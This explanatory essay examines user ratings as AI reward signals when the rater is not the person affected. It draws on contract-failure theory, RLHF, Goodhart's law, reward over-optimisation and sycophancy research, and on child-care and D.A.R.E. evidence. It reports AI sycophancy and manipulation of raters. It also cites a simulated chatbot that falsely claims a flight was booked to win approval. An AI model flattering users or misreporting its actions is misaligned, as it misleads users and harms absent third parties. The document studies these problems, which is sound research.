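# User ratings as reward signals when the rater is not the person affected

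## Who pays, who rates and who is affected?

A user rating is a score of approval that someone gives to a service or an answer, such as stars on a review site, a reply to a satisfaction survey, or a thumbs-up under a chatbot's message. Because benefit is slow and expensive to observe, organisations use ratings as a proxy, which means they measure approval in place of the benefit they care about. Ratings can also shape the service. A charity may drop a programme that its donors dislike, and an AI company may train its model to write answers that people score highly. In AI training, the reward signal is the number that the training process pushes a model to increase, and much of it has come from human ratings.

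Ratings are most dependable in places like a café, where the customer who rates the lunch also paid for it and ate it. She can judge the price, and she knows whether the soup was cold. Her score will miss a few things, such as the kitchen's hygiene or the noise that reaches the flat upstairs, but she is the best person to judge whether the lunch was good.

A service has a payer who funds it, a rater who scores it, and a beneficiary whom it exists to help. One person can fill all three roles. There may also be an affected third party, who is affected by the service without paying for it, rating it or being its intended recipient.

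At a nursery the parent still pays and rates, but the child spends the day there. The parent sees the room for a few minutes each morning and evening, and a two-year-old can say little about the hours in between. Parents themselves also benefit from things like long opening hours or a short drive, and their scores may well reflect that.

When a clinic runs on donations, donors pay for the care that patients receive. Donors read an annual report and decide whether to give again, and that decision acts as a rating that affects the clinic's income. The patients know how the staff treated them, but the clinic's income does not depend on their opinion.

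Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a quarrel with a partner, asks who was in the right, and presses thumbs-up under the reply. As in the café example, the user is both the rater and the intended beneficiary. But the partner is also affected by whatever the user does next, and can't rate the reply. It is also less clear who pays. The user may have a subscription, but the AI company funds the training and decides what to do with the ratings.

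| Arrangement | Payer | Rater | Beneficiary | Affected third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch in a café | Customer | Customer | Customer | Usually nobody; perhaps the neighbours upstairs |
| Nursery place | Parent | Parent | Child | The child's later classmates and teachers |
| Nursing home | Often an insurer | A relative | Resident | Family members who had no say in the choice |
| Donor-funded clinic | Donor | Donor, by giving again or not | Patients | Neighbours who could catch an untreated infection |
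| Chatbot advice about a quarrel | AI company, partly from subscriptions | User | User | The user's partner |
| Paid comparison of chatbot answers | AI company | Annotator | Future users with similar questions | People whom those users then deal with |

These are only typical cases. A clinic that surveys its patients has a second set of raters, and a nursing-home resident in good health may give the ratings herself.

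### Contract failure

Legal scholars and economists studied this separation of roles long before anyone trained a chatbot. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), Henry Hansmann asked why nonprofits supply some services but rarely others. As Hwang and Lund (2025) summarise his argument, a market serves buyers only if they can compare what is on offer, agree clear terms with the seller, and find out afterwards whether the seller kept to them. When buyers cannot do these things, competition no longer protects them, a situation Hansmann called contract failure.

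The clearest case is a buyer who does not receive the service. Hansmann (1981), in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law*, imagines a profit-seeking firm that promises to deliver a hundred pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa for every ten dollars it receives. The donor is buying milk for somebody else and, having no contact with the children, has no simple way of learning whether it arrived. The firm's owners can therefore send less milk and keep the difference. The children would notice, but they have no payment to withhold. A satisfaction survey of donors would not help much, because they could sincerely give the firm five stars based on its letters and photographs.

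Hansmann's remedy was the nonprofit form. Because the people who control a nonprofit cannot distribute its profits to themselves, they have less to gain from cheating. But *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, because poor service saves effort as well as money, and managers who cannot keep the money can still benefit from working less. The paper still assumes that some buyers cannot judge what they have bought, which is the part of Hansmann's theory that matters for ratings.

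Hansmann applied the idea of contract failure to charities and also to nursing homes, hospitals, day care and schools, where he thought it was much weaker. In *Consumer Perceptions of Nonprofit Enterprise*, a reply to a critic, he grants that people who buy a service for their own use are far better placed to control its quality. About five in six private nursing homes ran for profit at the time, so most customers evidently did not insist on a nonprofit. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* goes further and limits contract failure to donors, because it considers the distinction between donors and customers critical.

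The nursery fits awkwardly into that distinction, because the parent is a customer but does not receive the care. Hansmann cites early results from a telephone survey of day-care users by James Newton, in which 55% of those with an opinion thought it difficult for parents to judge the quality of their children's care. The survey is small and more than forty years old, and it measured how hard parents thought the task was, which may differ from how well they did it. Still, it suggests that quality is hard to judge whenever one person pays and another receives the service, whether or not the money is a gift.

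Hwang and Lund object that buyers today are better informed than Hansmann supposed, because parents can consult online rankings, review sites, guidebooks and professional advisers, and similar sources cover hospitals and nursing homes. This is surely true to some extent, but it depends on who wrote the reviews. An inspector who spends a day in the classroom knows something that parents do not. Other parents have the same limited view of the school, so averaging a hundred of their reviews evens out the unusually harsh and the easily pleased but doesn't reveal what all of them miss.

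### How a rating becomes a reward signal

The language models behind chatbots first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing. This alone does not make them answer questions well, and nobody can write a formula for a good answer that a training process could follow. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on the subject, describes human preferences as the proxy that developers use instead. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

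The first raters are annotators, whom the developer pays to judge answers. An annotator sees a prompt and two or more answers, and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert notes, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the judgment is relative, so if both answers are wrong, the annotator can still prefer one and the model can still learn from that choice.

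The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, so that no person has to read every answer the chatbot produces in training. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) writes the reward model as a function R(p, q, o): it takes an instruction p, a query q and a candidate output o, and returns a score. In the usual formulation, the gap between the scores of two answers gives the probability that an annotator would prefer the first:

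P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 50%. If A leads by two points, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible. This calculation uses only the annotators' preferences, so it leaves out what later happened to anyone who followed the advice, unless the annotators foresaw it.

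Reinforcement learning is the last step. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The more strongly this process optimizes the score, the more any gap between score and benefit matters, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

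The method is very effective at producing answers that raters like. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied it to GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained on human feedback to those from the full-sized original. But these were OpenAI's own labelers, judging answers to prompts that its customers had submitted.

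Separating the rater from the asker has advantages as well as disadvantages. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A stranger would have less reason to reward it, since people are presumably more open to flattery when their own opinion is at stake, but would also know less about what the asker needed. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who compares the answers should also be the person who wrote the prompt. In a long conversation, it is also hard to have someone else choose between the answers at each turn, because the conversation has to continue in real time.

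Users also rate answers to their own questions by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each rating covers a single answer, so the method of comparing two answers does not apply directly. Developers can instead use algorithms such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from ratings of single answers.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give several reasons why companies want to train on user feedback. It is free, whereas Lambert gives about $500,000 as the price of a smaller contract for annotators' comparisons. It also keeps arriving for as long as people use the product, so training can continue without more manual labelling. It could help a model adapt to each user's preferences, and it fits the company's commercial interests because satisfied users tend to use the product more. That commercial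 benefit calls for caution, since a user who enjoyed bad advice may come back just as readily as one who received good advice. OpenAI used thumbs data as an additional reward signal in a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. It still considers the signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are only one of the signals that shape current chatbots. OpenAI says its reward signals also cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec, a written statement of how its models should behave. Other AI models now do much of the judging. Lambert reports in *Lecture 7* that AI feedback became the default after some early debate about whether it worked, and estimates that it costs less than one cent per comparison, while human feedback costs one to ten dollars or more. In Constitutional AI,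 a method that Anthropic developed for its Claude models, a model critiques and compares answers according to a written set of principles. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning describes rubrics as extending this idea to task-specific criteria.

Lambert says that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He repeats a rule of thumb that human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgements are consistent but have biases that are harder to remove. Written rules may have an advantage over a thumbs-up, because whoever writes them can instruct the judge to consider the absent partner, if the writer thinks of the partner.

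### Four reasons why a rating can miss someone else's benefit

Hansmann was concerned with buyers who cannot check what they paid for, and Williams and colleagues with users whose approval a model can win by bad means. Between them they suggest most of what can go wrong when one person rates and another lives with the result. There are four reasons to keep apart:

1. The rater cannot see the benefit.
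2. The rater wants something else.
3. The rating comes before the effect.
4. The people affected are not among the raters.

The donor who pays for dried milk cannot see the benefit, and the parent at the nursery cannot see it for most of the day. Chatbot users can be in the same position even when the service is for them. In one situation that Williams and colleagues simulate, a chatbot tries to make a booking with a software tool, which returns an error. The user sees only the chatbot's message, not the error. If the chatbot falsely says that a flight is booked, the user will be satisfied until the day of travel. Better information from an inspector, a delivery record or a log of what the software did would help in all these cases.

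Information helps much less when the rater wants something other than quality. A parent may know that a nursery is mediocre and still score it highly because it stays open until seven. A user may half suspect that a quarrel was his own fault and still reward the answer that takes his side. Williams and colleagues list this wish for validation as one reason for imperfect feedback. A rarer and nastier reason they list is that some users deliberately reward harmful behaviour to steer the model towards it. Sycophancy is mainly a problem of what raters want, although users who cannot tell that a flattering answer is wrong will reward it too.

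Even a well-informed, well-meaning rater can misjudge an answer by rating it too early. The thumbs-up button sits directly under the answer, so most users presumably press it before they have acted on the advice. They might deliver the apology or the ultimatum the next day, and its consequences come later still. Williams and colleagues call this myopia and add that current reinforcement learning techniques compound the problem by maximising only short-term outcomes. The obvious response is to collect hindsight feedback, a rating that the user gives after seeing the consequences.

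None of this helps people who never get to rate. Williams and colleagues list ways that users misjudge an answer or reward the wrong thing, but they don't include these people. Even when a user is honest, patient and correct about her own interests, the advice she gets can be bad for her partner. Collecting more ratings from people who ask about their quarrels does not change this, because their partners still don't rate the advice. A partner who also consulted a chatbot would have rated a different answer.

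All four problems can occur in a single conversation. A user who asks for advice about a quarrel with his partner has seen only his own side of it, hopes to hear that he was right, and rates the answer before speaking to his partner. The partner gives no rating. If the company asked the user again a month later, he would know how the advice had turned out for him. He might also know how it had turned out for his partner, but the company would have only his account.

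## When can one person's rating stand in for another's benefit?

The partner in the quarrel never rates the reply, but the user's rating may still give the partner some protection, because clear and accurate advice tends to help both people and users tend to like it. The amount of protection depends on what else users like and how strongly the company trains its model to please them.

### A worked example

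Suppose every reply has a quality q and a degree of flattery f. In the chatbot's ordinary output these are independent standard normal variables. Each averages zero, about two-thirds of replies fall between −1 and 1, and a reply's quality gives no clue to its flattery. The user likes both equally. The partner gains from quality but loses from flattery, since a user who has just heard that he was right is less likely to apologise. The user's rating R and the partner's benefit B are then:

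R = q + f

B = q − 0.5f

Quality raises both scores, while flattery pushes them in opposite directions. The scores' covariance, a measure of how much two quantities move together, is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Dividing by the two standard deviations, √2 and √1.25, gives a correlation of about 0.32. A researcher who compared ratings with the partner's benefit would find this modest positive correlation and might reasonably recommend the rating as a proxy.

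If the company uses the rating only to choose among replies, the partner gains. Suppose the chatbot writes 16 replies to each question and shows the user the one with the highest R. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages about 1.77, and R has a standard deviation of √2, so the chosen reply's rating averages about 2.50. Quality and flattery vary equally, so each accounts for half of this, or 1.25. The partner's benefit is 1.25 − 0.5 × 1.25, or about 0.62, compared with zero for an average reply.

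Training goes further, because it changes what the chatbot writes. Suppose that raising quality or flattery takes effort, and that flattery takes less. Training then sets q and f to maximise:

q + f − (q² + f²/4)/2

The first part is the rating, and the rest is a penalty for effort. The penalty grows with the squares of quality and flattery, so each extra unit of either adds more to it than the last. A small increase in quality adds 1 per unit to the rating and q per unit to the penalty, so training stops at q = 1. Flattery also adds 1 per unit to the rating but only f/4 per unit to the penalty, so training continues to f = 4. The rating reaches 5, and the partner's benefit falls to 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.

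| | Quality | Flattery | User's rating | Partner's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 16 replies | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 0.62 |
| After training | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

Choosing among 16 replies raised quality and flattery by equal amounts, whereas training produced four times as much flattery as quality because flattery was easier to produce. The user's tastes and the effects of quality and flattery on the partner were the same in both cases. If quality and flattery had been equally hard to produce, training would have stopped at q = 1 and f = 1, and the partner would have gained 0.5. The partner breaks even when flattery is half as hard to produce as quality, and loses when it is easier than that.

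These figures are invented, but flattery is plausibly easier to produce than good advice. A chatbot can tell anyone they were right, but to give good advice about a quarrel it needs some understanding of what happened. The company would not notice the problem from the ratings, since they are twice as high after training as with the best of 16.

### Effects that the score leaves out

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a version of this problem in the design of pay. Their paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) considers a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, stronger rewards for the measured ones draw effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity or creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.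 A fixed wage can therefore be better than rewarding only the measured tasks.

In the worked example, flattery hurts the partner directly rather than by taking effort away from quality. A weaker incentive would still help, but only partly. If the rating counted for half as much in training, the result would be q = 0.5, f = 2 and B = −0.5, a smaller loss for the partner.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares people who design reward functions with people who write contracts. Neither can put everything they want into terms that another party, or a learning algorithm, will act on. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model what happens to the things left out. In their model, people value L attributes of the world, but the AI system's score depends on only J of them (J < L). Because resources are limited, the system can trade away some of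 any unscored attribute for more of a scored one. If optimisation converges, every unscored attribute therefore ends at its lowest possible value.

This need not leave people worse off overall, since the gains might outweigh the losses. A second theorem gives the condition under which they do not. For every level of welfare, the set of feasible states that people value at or above that level must be closed and bounded, which means that ever larger gains in one attribute cannot keep making up for ever larger losses in another. Optimising any incomplete score then eventually pushes people's overall welfare below any given level, provided the missing attribute can fall far enough.

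Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They put only revenue and engagement quality into the score, because revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same eventually happens whichever two of the four attributes the score contains.

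The community in this example is in much the same position as the partner, since its well-being matters but is not included in the score. The theorem does assume that optimisation continues indefinitely and that the score never changes. In the same model, people can end up better off if they revise the score at regular intervals, but to help the partner, someone would first have to notice the loss.

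### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when someone relies on it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Some of the selection goes to whatever else is in the proxy, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much. When the proxy is the goal plus independent noise, and both are normal, the goal's share of any rise in the proxy is:

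variance of the goal / (variance of the goal + variance of the noise)

In the worked example, quality and flattery each have a variance of 1, so quality accounts for half the rise in the rating. A rating of 2.50 therefore came with a quality of only 1.25. This shortfall is harmless by itself, because quality still rises whenever the rating does.

Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. Strong optimisation reaches cases far outside the range in which anyone observed the correlation, and the relation may be quite different there. In the worked example, training ended at f = 4, a level of flattery that only about one in 30,000 of the chatbot's original replies reached. *Embedded Agency* points out that the relation can change sharply and with little warning.

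*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes causal Goodhart as the mistake of intervening on one quantity to change another that is correlated with it but not caused by it. For example, well-run clinics may send their donors more detailed annual reports. If donors start to reward detailed reports, a clinic can hire a better writer without changing how it treats its patients.

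In adversarial Goodhart, somebody games the proxy. When the proxy is a person's approval, one way to game it is to influence that person. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, explain that a system trained on feedback has an incentive to influence whoever gives it, especially if doing so is easy. Even with this incentive, training may never produce the behaviour. Gao and colleagues thought the models they studied in 2022 were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

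The harm from optimising ratings also depends on how their errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. If very large gaps are not especially rare, a search for the highest score is likely to find replies whose score is mostly error.

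Even a small error in a proxy reward can keep a system from pursuing the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that can either stay at an intermediate goal or move on to a final goal with reward M, after which it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy reward is correct except that it gives M/20 for being at the intermediate goal. A system that maximises its average proxy reward stays there permanently, because a steady M/20 gives a higher average than an occasional M. A user's goodwill could be such an intermediate goal. Some goodwill is useful because people seldom take advice from a source they dislike, but a model rewarded for goodwill itself may have little reason to go on to give useful advice that the user doesn't want to hear.

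### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how the damage grows with optimisation. Human judgements were too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

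The gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept climbing. To describe the curve they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's output has moved from the original's. With d as its square root, the gold score for picking the best of n answers was:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors overtake it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it on up to 60,000.

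Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalising distance from the original model had about the same effect as stopping early.

Later work extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. When data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons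 to a million doubles log M and so raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

All three studies measure how well optimisation serves the rater, or a model standing in for the rater. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, since labels can also differ from what people want. What the rater wants can in turn differ from what benefits the partner. More comparisons help a reward model predict what users like, but the worked example assumed perfect prediction and the partner still lost.

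### When training makes a model more sycophantic

A rating can favour flattery without training making the model more flattering. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which it does. They start from the ideal solution of the usual training problem, in which the developer maximises reward but penalises KL divergence from the original model. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the optimisation pressure (unrelated to the β in the curves above), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Answers with high rewards become more common, and so does any behaviour that tends to accompany them:

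change in a behaviour = covariance(behaviour, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

Both terms on the right refer to the original model's answers. Under light training pressure, the change is close to β times the covariance between the behaviour and the reward itself. Suppose a prompt contains a false belief, and each answer either agrees with it or corrects it. Light training makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Heavy training can make agreeing answers more common even when their average reward is lower, because a few with exceptionally high rewards start to dominate the average. If the original model almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little agreement to amplify.

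The reward gap comes from how annotators judge pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. It depends on the average log-odds of their preferences, not on the share of votes. Suppose annotators compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer agreement 60% of the time against each of nine corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is superb. The nine mild preferences contribute about 0.41 each to the total log-odds and the strong one about −4.60, so the total is slightly negative. The learned reward therefore favours correction on average, even though annotators chose agreement more often.

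To see how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues tested factual questions where the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored the answers with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, picking the best of N answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts but less common on the rest, which were the majority. RLHF therefore does not have to make a model sycophantic. The theory assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, which real training only approximates.

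Lambert leaves open whether the person who wrote the prompt should also rate the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that having the same person do both makes the bias worse, since a rater who shares the prompt's mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it.

The covariance formula applies to harm to a partner as well as to sycophancy, and it explains what went wrong in the worked example. The effort penalty there, (q² + f²/4)/2, equals the KL divergence from shifting average quality and flattery to q and f in a chatbot whose flattery has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. Across that chatbot's replies, the covariance between R and B is 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, so training with β = 1 lowers the partner's benefit by 1. Across the original replies, the covariance was 0.5, and the same training would have raised the partner's benefit by 0.5. The researcher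 who recommended the rating had measured the correlation correctly, but on replies with much less variation in flattery than training could produce.

### One model, many people

The people a model affects may want different things from it. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) offer a way to calculate who gains and who loses. They describe each possible answer by a list of features. For any pair of answers, they subtract the second answer's features from the first's and multiply the result by how far the model's probability of picking the first exceeds one half. The average of these products over all the questions the model will face is its impact vector. Each person's preference vector records how much she values each feature. Her welfare, compared with a model that picks answers by coin flip, is the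 inner product of the two vectors (the sum of their feature-by-feature products).

The worked example fits a simplified version of this form. The user's preference vector is (1, 1), the partner's is (1, −0.5), and training on the user's rating gives average effects of (1, 4). The inner products are 5 for the user and −1 for the partner, as before. If the company instead maximises the sum of R and B with the same total effort, the best choice is q = 2 and f = 2, which gives the user 4 and the partner 1.

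| Training target | Effects (q, f) | User | Partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's rating | (1, 4) | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| User's rating plus partner's benefit | (2, 2) | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove the general version, which uses the effects of the model that maximises total welfare minus those of the RLHF model. Here that difference is (1, −2). Anyone whose preference vector has a positive inner product with the difference loses from RLHF, and anyone with a negative one gains. The inner product is 2 for the partner, who loses, and −1 for the user, who is better off with the flattering model and so has no reason to complain about it.

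They also show whose preferences RLHF serves. If the training questions resemble those the model later faces, RLHF has the same average effect as picking an annotator at random for each question and following that person's choice. Whoever recruits the annotators therefore decides how much each preference counts. People who gave no feedback have zero weight, and benefit only to the extent that the annotators happen to share their preferences. The user's preference for quality gives the partner some protection, but not against flattery.

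Giving the existing annotators different weights cannot fix this, because on any single comparison the resulting model's preference must lie within the range of the annotators' own. If they all like flattery, no set of weights produces a model that penalizes it.

The framework assumes linear utilities, meaning that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the listed features. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the list may include squares and combinations of simpler features. When Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared terms in four sets of real choices, using the linear model's decisions reduced total welfare by at most 4%. The list may also omit something important, which is a more serious worry. If no feature records how an answer treats an absent person, the calculation will not include that person's loss.

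The framework also infers welfare from people's own choices. It counts a user who enjoys flattery and regrets it a month later as having gained, so it doesn't address ratings that come too early or reward the wrong thing. Giving feedback doesn't guarantee a good result either. Among 2,387 annotators who compared chatbot answers, some did worse than under a coin flip, both with RLHF and with the model that maximised total welfare. A developer can set a minimum for each person's welfare, which lowers the average somewhat, but only for people whose preferences it has estimated.

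### Conditions for a safe substitute

A rating can stand in for another person's benefit, however strongly a system is optimized for it, if the rater and the affected person value the same features in the same proportions. Whatever raises the rating then raises the benefit too. The café customer comes close to meeting this condition because she is both the rater and the person affected, and she can taste the soup. A parent and a child at a nursery probably agree about kind staff but disagree about long opening hours.

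When the interests of the rater and the affected person only partly overlap, the rating must be positively correlated with benefit across the answers or services that optimisation can reach. This is likely when things that please the rater but harm someone else are rare or hard to produce, and less likely as the system gets better at producing them. Optimising only lightly helps because it keeps the results close to cases where somebody has checked the correlation. Choosing among a few existing nurseries by their ratings is therefore safer than letting a nursery redesign itself around its ratings.

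It also matters how much worse the unrated effects can get. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem requires that an attribute missing from the rating have plenty of room to drop. An independent minimum standard, such as a legal limit on the number of children per carer, limits that drop and so can make a mediocre rating tolerable. Advice about a quarrel has no obvious equivalent.

Ratings cannot be used to check whether these conditions hold. In the worked example, they were highest when the partner was worst off. Checking requires measuring the benefit directly for at least a sample of the people affected, and measuring it again after optimisation, because the original correlation of 0.32 was accurate but could not be used to predict the effect of training.

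## Do ratings match measured benefit in schools, clinics and social programmes?

Researchers have occasionally collected both a rating and a separate measure of benefit for the same service. Sometimes the rater is not the person affected, as when a parent rates a child's nursery. In other cases people rate a service meant to benefit them, but do so before its effects appear or without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

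| Service | Payer | Rater | Person affected | Separate measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child care | Parent, sometimes with a subsidy | Parent | Child | Trained observers' scores |
| Drug education at school | Mostly the public | Schools and police, by keeping the programme | Pupils | Pupils' drug use |
| Job training | Government | Trainee | Trainee | A randomised experiment |
| Course at a military academy | Government | Student | The same student, later on | Results in the next courses |
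| Video visit for a cold | Patient or insurer | Patient | Patient, and anyone who later needs the antibiotic | Whether the doctor prescribed an antibiotic |

The measures in the last column are proxies too. A good score from an observer does not guarantee that a child will thrive, and an unnecessary antibiotic only sometimes does harm. But these measures don't depend on the rater's opinion, so they can show where that opinion is wrong.

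### Parents rating their children's care

*Can consumers detect lemons?* (Mocan, 2006) compares parents' ratings of child care with those of trained observers at 400 centres in four American states. In 1993, two observers spent a day at each centre and scored its classrooms from 1 to 7 on things such as meals, naps, toys and how staff talked with the children. About 3,500 parents rated their own child's classroom on the same scale. On 19 items surveyed for both toddlers and older children, parents gave an average score of 5.46 and observers 4.29.

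Parents gave higher ratings than the observers on all 19 items, including things they could easily see. They rated how clean staff kept the children almost two points higher, for example, and a parent can check that at pick-up time. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from parents using the scale more generously. If every parent just added a point or two, the ratings would still rank the classrooms correctly. Mocan tested this, and for about 70% of the items the data were consistent with parents' ratings rising point for point with the observers' until parents reached the top of the scale.

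Suppose parents rate classrooms on a scale that stops at 7 and add two points to the true quality. A classroom that deserves a 3 gets a 5, but classrooms that deserve a 5, a 6 and a 7 all get a 7. A family can then use the ratings to avoid a bad nursery, but not to tell an adequate one from an excellent one. An adequate nursery also can't raise its ratings by improving. Mocan estimates that going from mediocre to good costs $243 to $324 per child per year, in 1993 dollars, and an owner who spent the money might have little evidence of the improvement to show parents. Economists call this a market for lemons, in which buyers who cannot recognise quality won't pay extra for it, so the better sellers leave.

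Parents also looked for clues about the things they couldn't see, and often misread them. Mocan classed an item, such as naps or meals, as hard to observe if at least 10% of parents answered "don't know". At nonprofit centres with a very articulate director, parents overrated these items by about half a point more than at other nonprofits. Centres with such directors did tend to be somewhat better, but not by as much as parents believed. Centres that took public money in return for meeting higher standards were also better, by roughly 0.4 points, but parents apparently gave them no credit for it.

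Parents who dropped in unexpectedly overrated their childcare centres by more than other parents did, so visiting did not obviously make ratings more accurate. In some of Mocan's models, parents who went by what their child said or did rated more accurately, which makes sense because the child is there all day.

Most parents said that nearly every item, taken individually, was very important for their child, so their errors do not seem to come from wanting something other than quality. The comparison has a more serious limitation, which is that the observers visited for only one day, possibly a bad one, while parents had seen the centre many times. However, good and bad days should roughly cancel out over 400 centres, and parents still failed Mocan's test of accuracy when he allowed for random error in the observers' scores. It is less certain how much the features the observers scored matter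 to children. Mocan reports a robust association between these features and children's development, but he says researchers had not settled how much of it was causal.

Parents' ratings have sometimes matched measured learning. In Ecuador, parents gave higher ratings to kindergarten teachers whose classes learned more, and trained observers also tended to score these teachers higher. American parents' opinions of their children's schools are strongly related to average test scores, although those averages depend heavily on which pupils a school enrols.

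### Benefits that only a comparison can show

D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education) sends police officers into American classrooms to teach children to refuse drugs. By 1994 it was the most widely used school drug-prevention programme in the country. Schools and police departments chose it, not the pupils, presumably with most parents' approval. Their decision to keep it works as a rating, like a donor's decision to give again, but a rough one, since a school might keep the programme to stay on good terms with the local police.

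But D.A.R.E. had almost no measured effect on pupils' drug use. *Project D.A.R.E. Outcome Effectiveness Revisited* (West and O'Neal, 2004) pooled the evaluations published in scientific journals and found an effect of 0.023 standard deviations. If drug use followed a bell curve, the average pupil who took the course would be doing better than about 51% of those who did not, where 50% would mean no effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.08, so the true effect could be zero and is very unlikely to be more than tiny.

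Henry Barry, who assessed West and O'Neal's paper for family doctors, criticised it for describing no search for unpublished evaluations and not grading the quality of those it used. He still accepted its conclusion, and pointed out that a 2003 review by the US General Accounting Office had reached the same one. Evaluations that find no effect are usually harder to publish, so a wider search would probably have lowered the estimate. *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review of the Effectiveness* (Pan and Bai, 2009) later covered 20 studies and again found a less than small effect on drug use.

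D.A.R.E. has since adopted a different curriculum, *keepin' it REAL*, so these results do not show whether today's lessons work. *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum* (Hansen, Beamon and colleagues, 2023) tested the version for ten-year-olds, but the pandemic interrupted the study. Of the 6,122 pupils who completed the first survey, only 24% completed a usable one a year later, which is a weak basis for any conclusion.

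The adults' approval is understandable. A teacher watching the lesson sees a friendly officer and an attentive class, and hears the children promise to refuse drugs. Most of them will then go some years without taking drugs, as most children that age would have done anyway. To learn whether the lessons helped, the teacher would need to know how the same children would have behaved without them.

Asking the beneficiaries instead doesn't solve this, because they lack the same comparison. Managers of job-training programmes often can't afford an experiment, so many survey the trainees, as Smith, Whalley and Wilcox note in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* To evaluate training under the Job Training Partnership Act, the American government did pay for an experiment, which assigned places to applicants at random. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, also by Smith, Whalley and Wilcox,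 compared the trainees' verdicts with estimates of impact from that experiment and found no relation.

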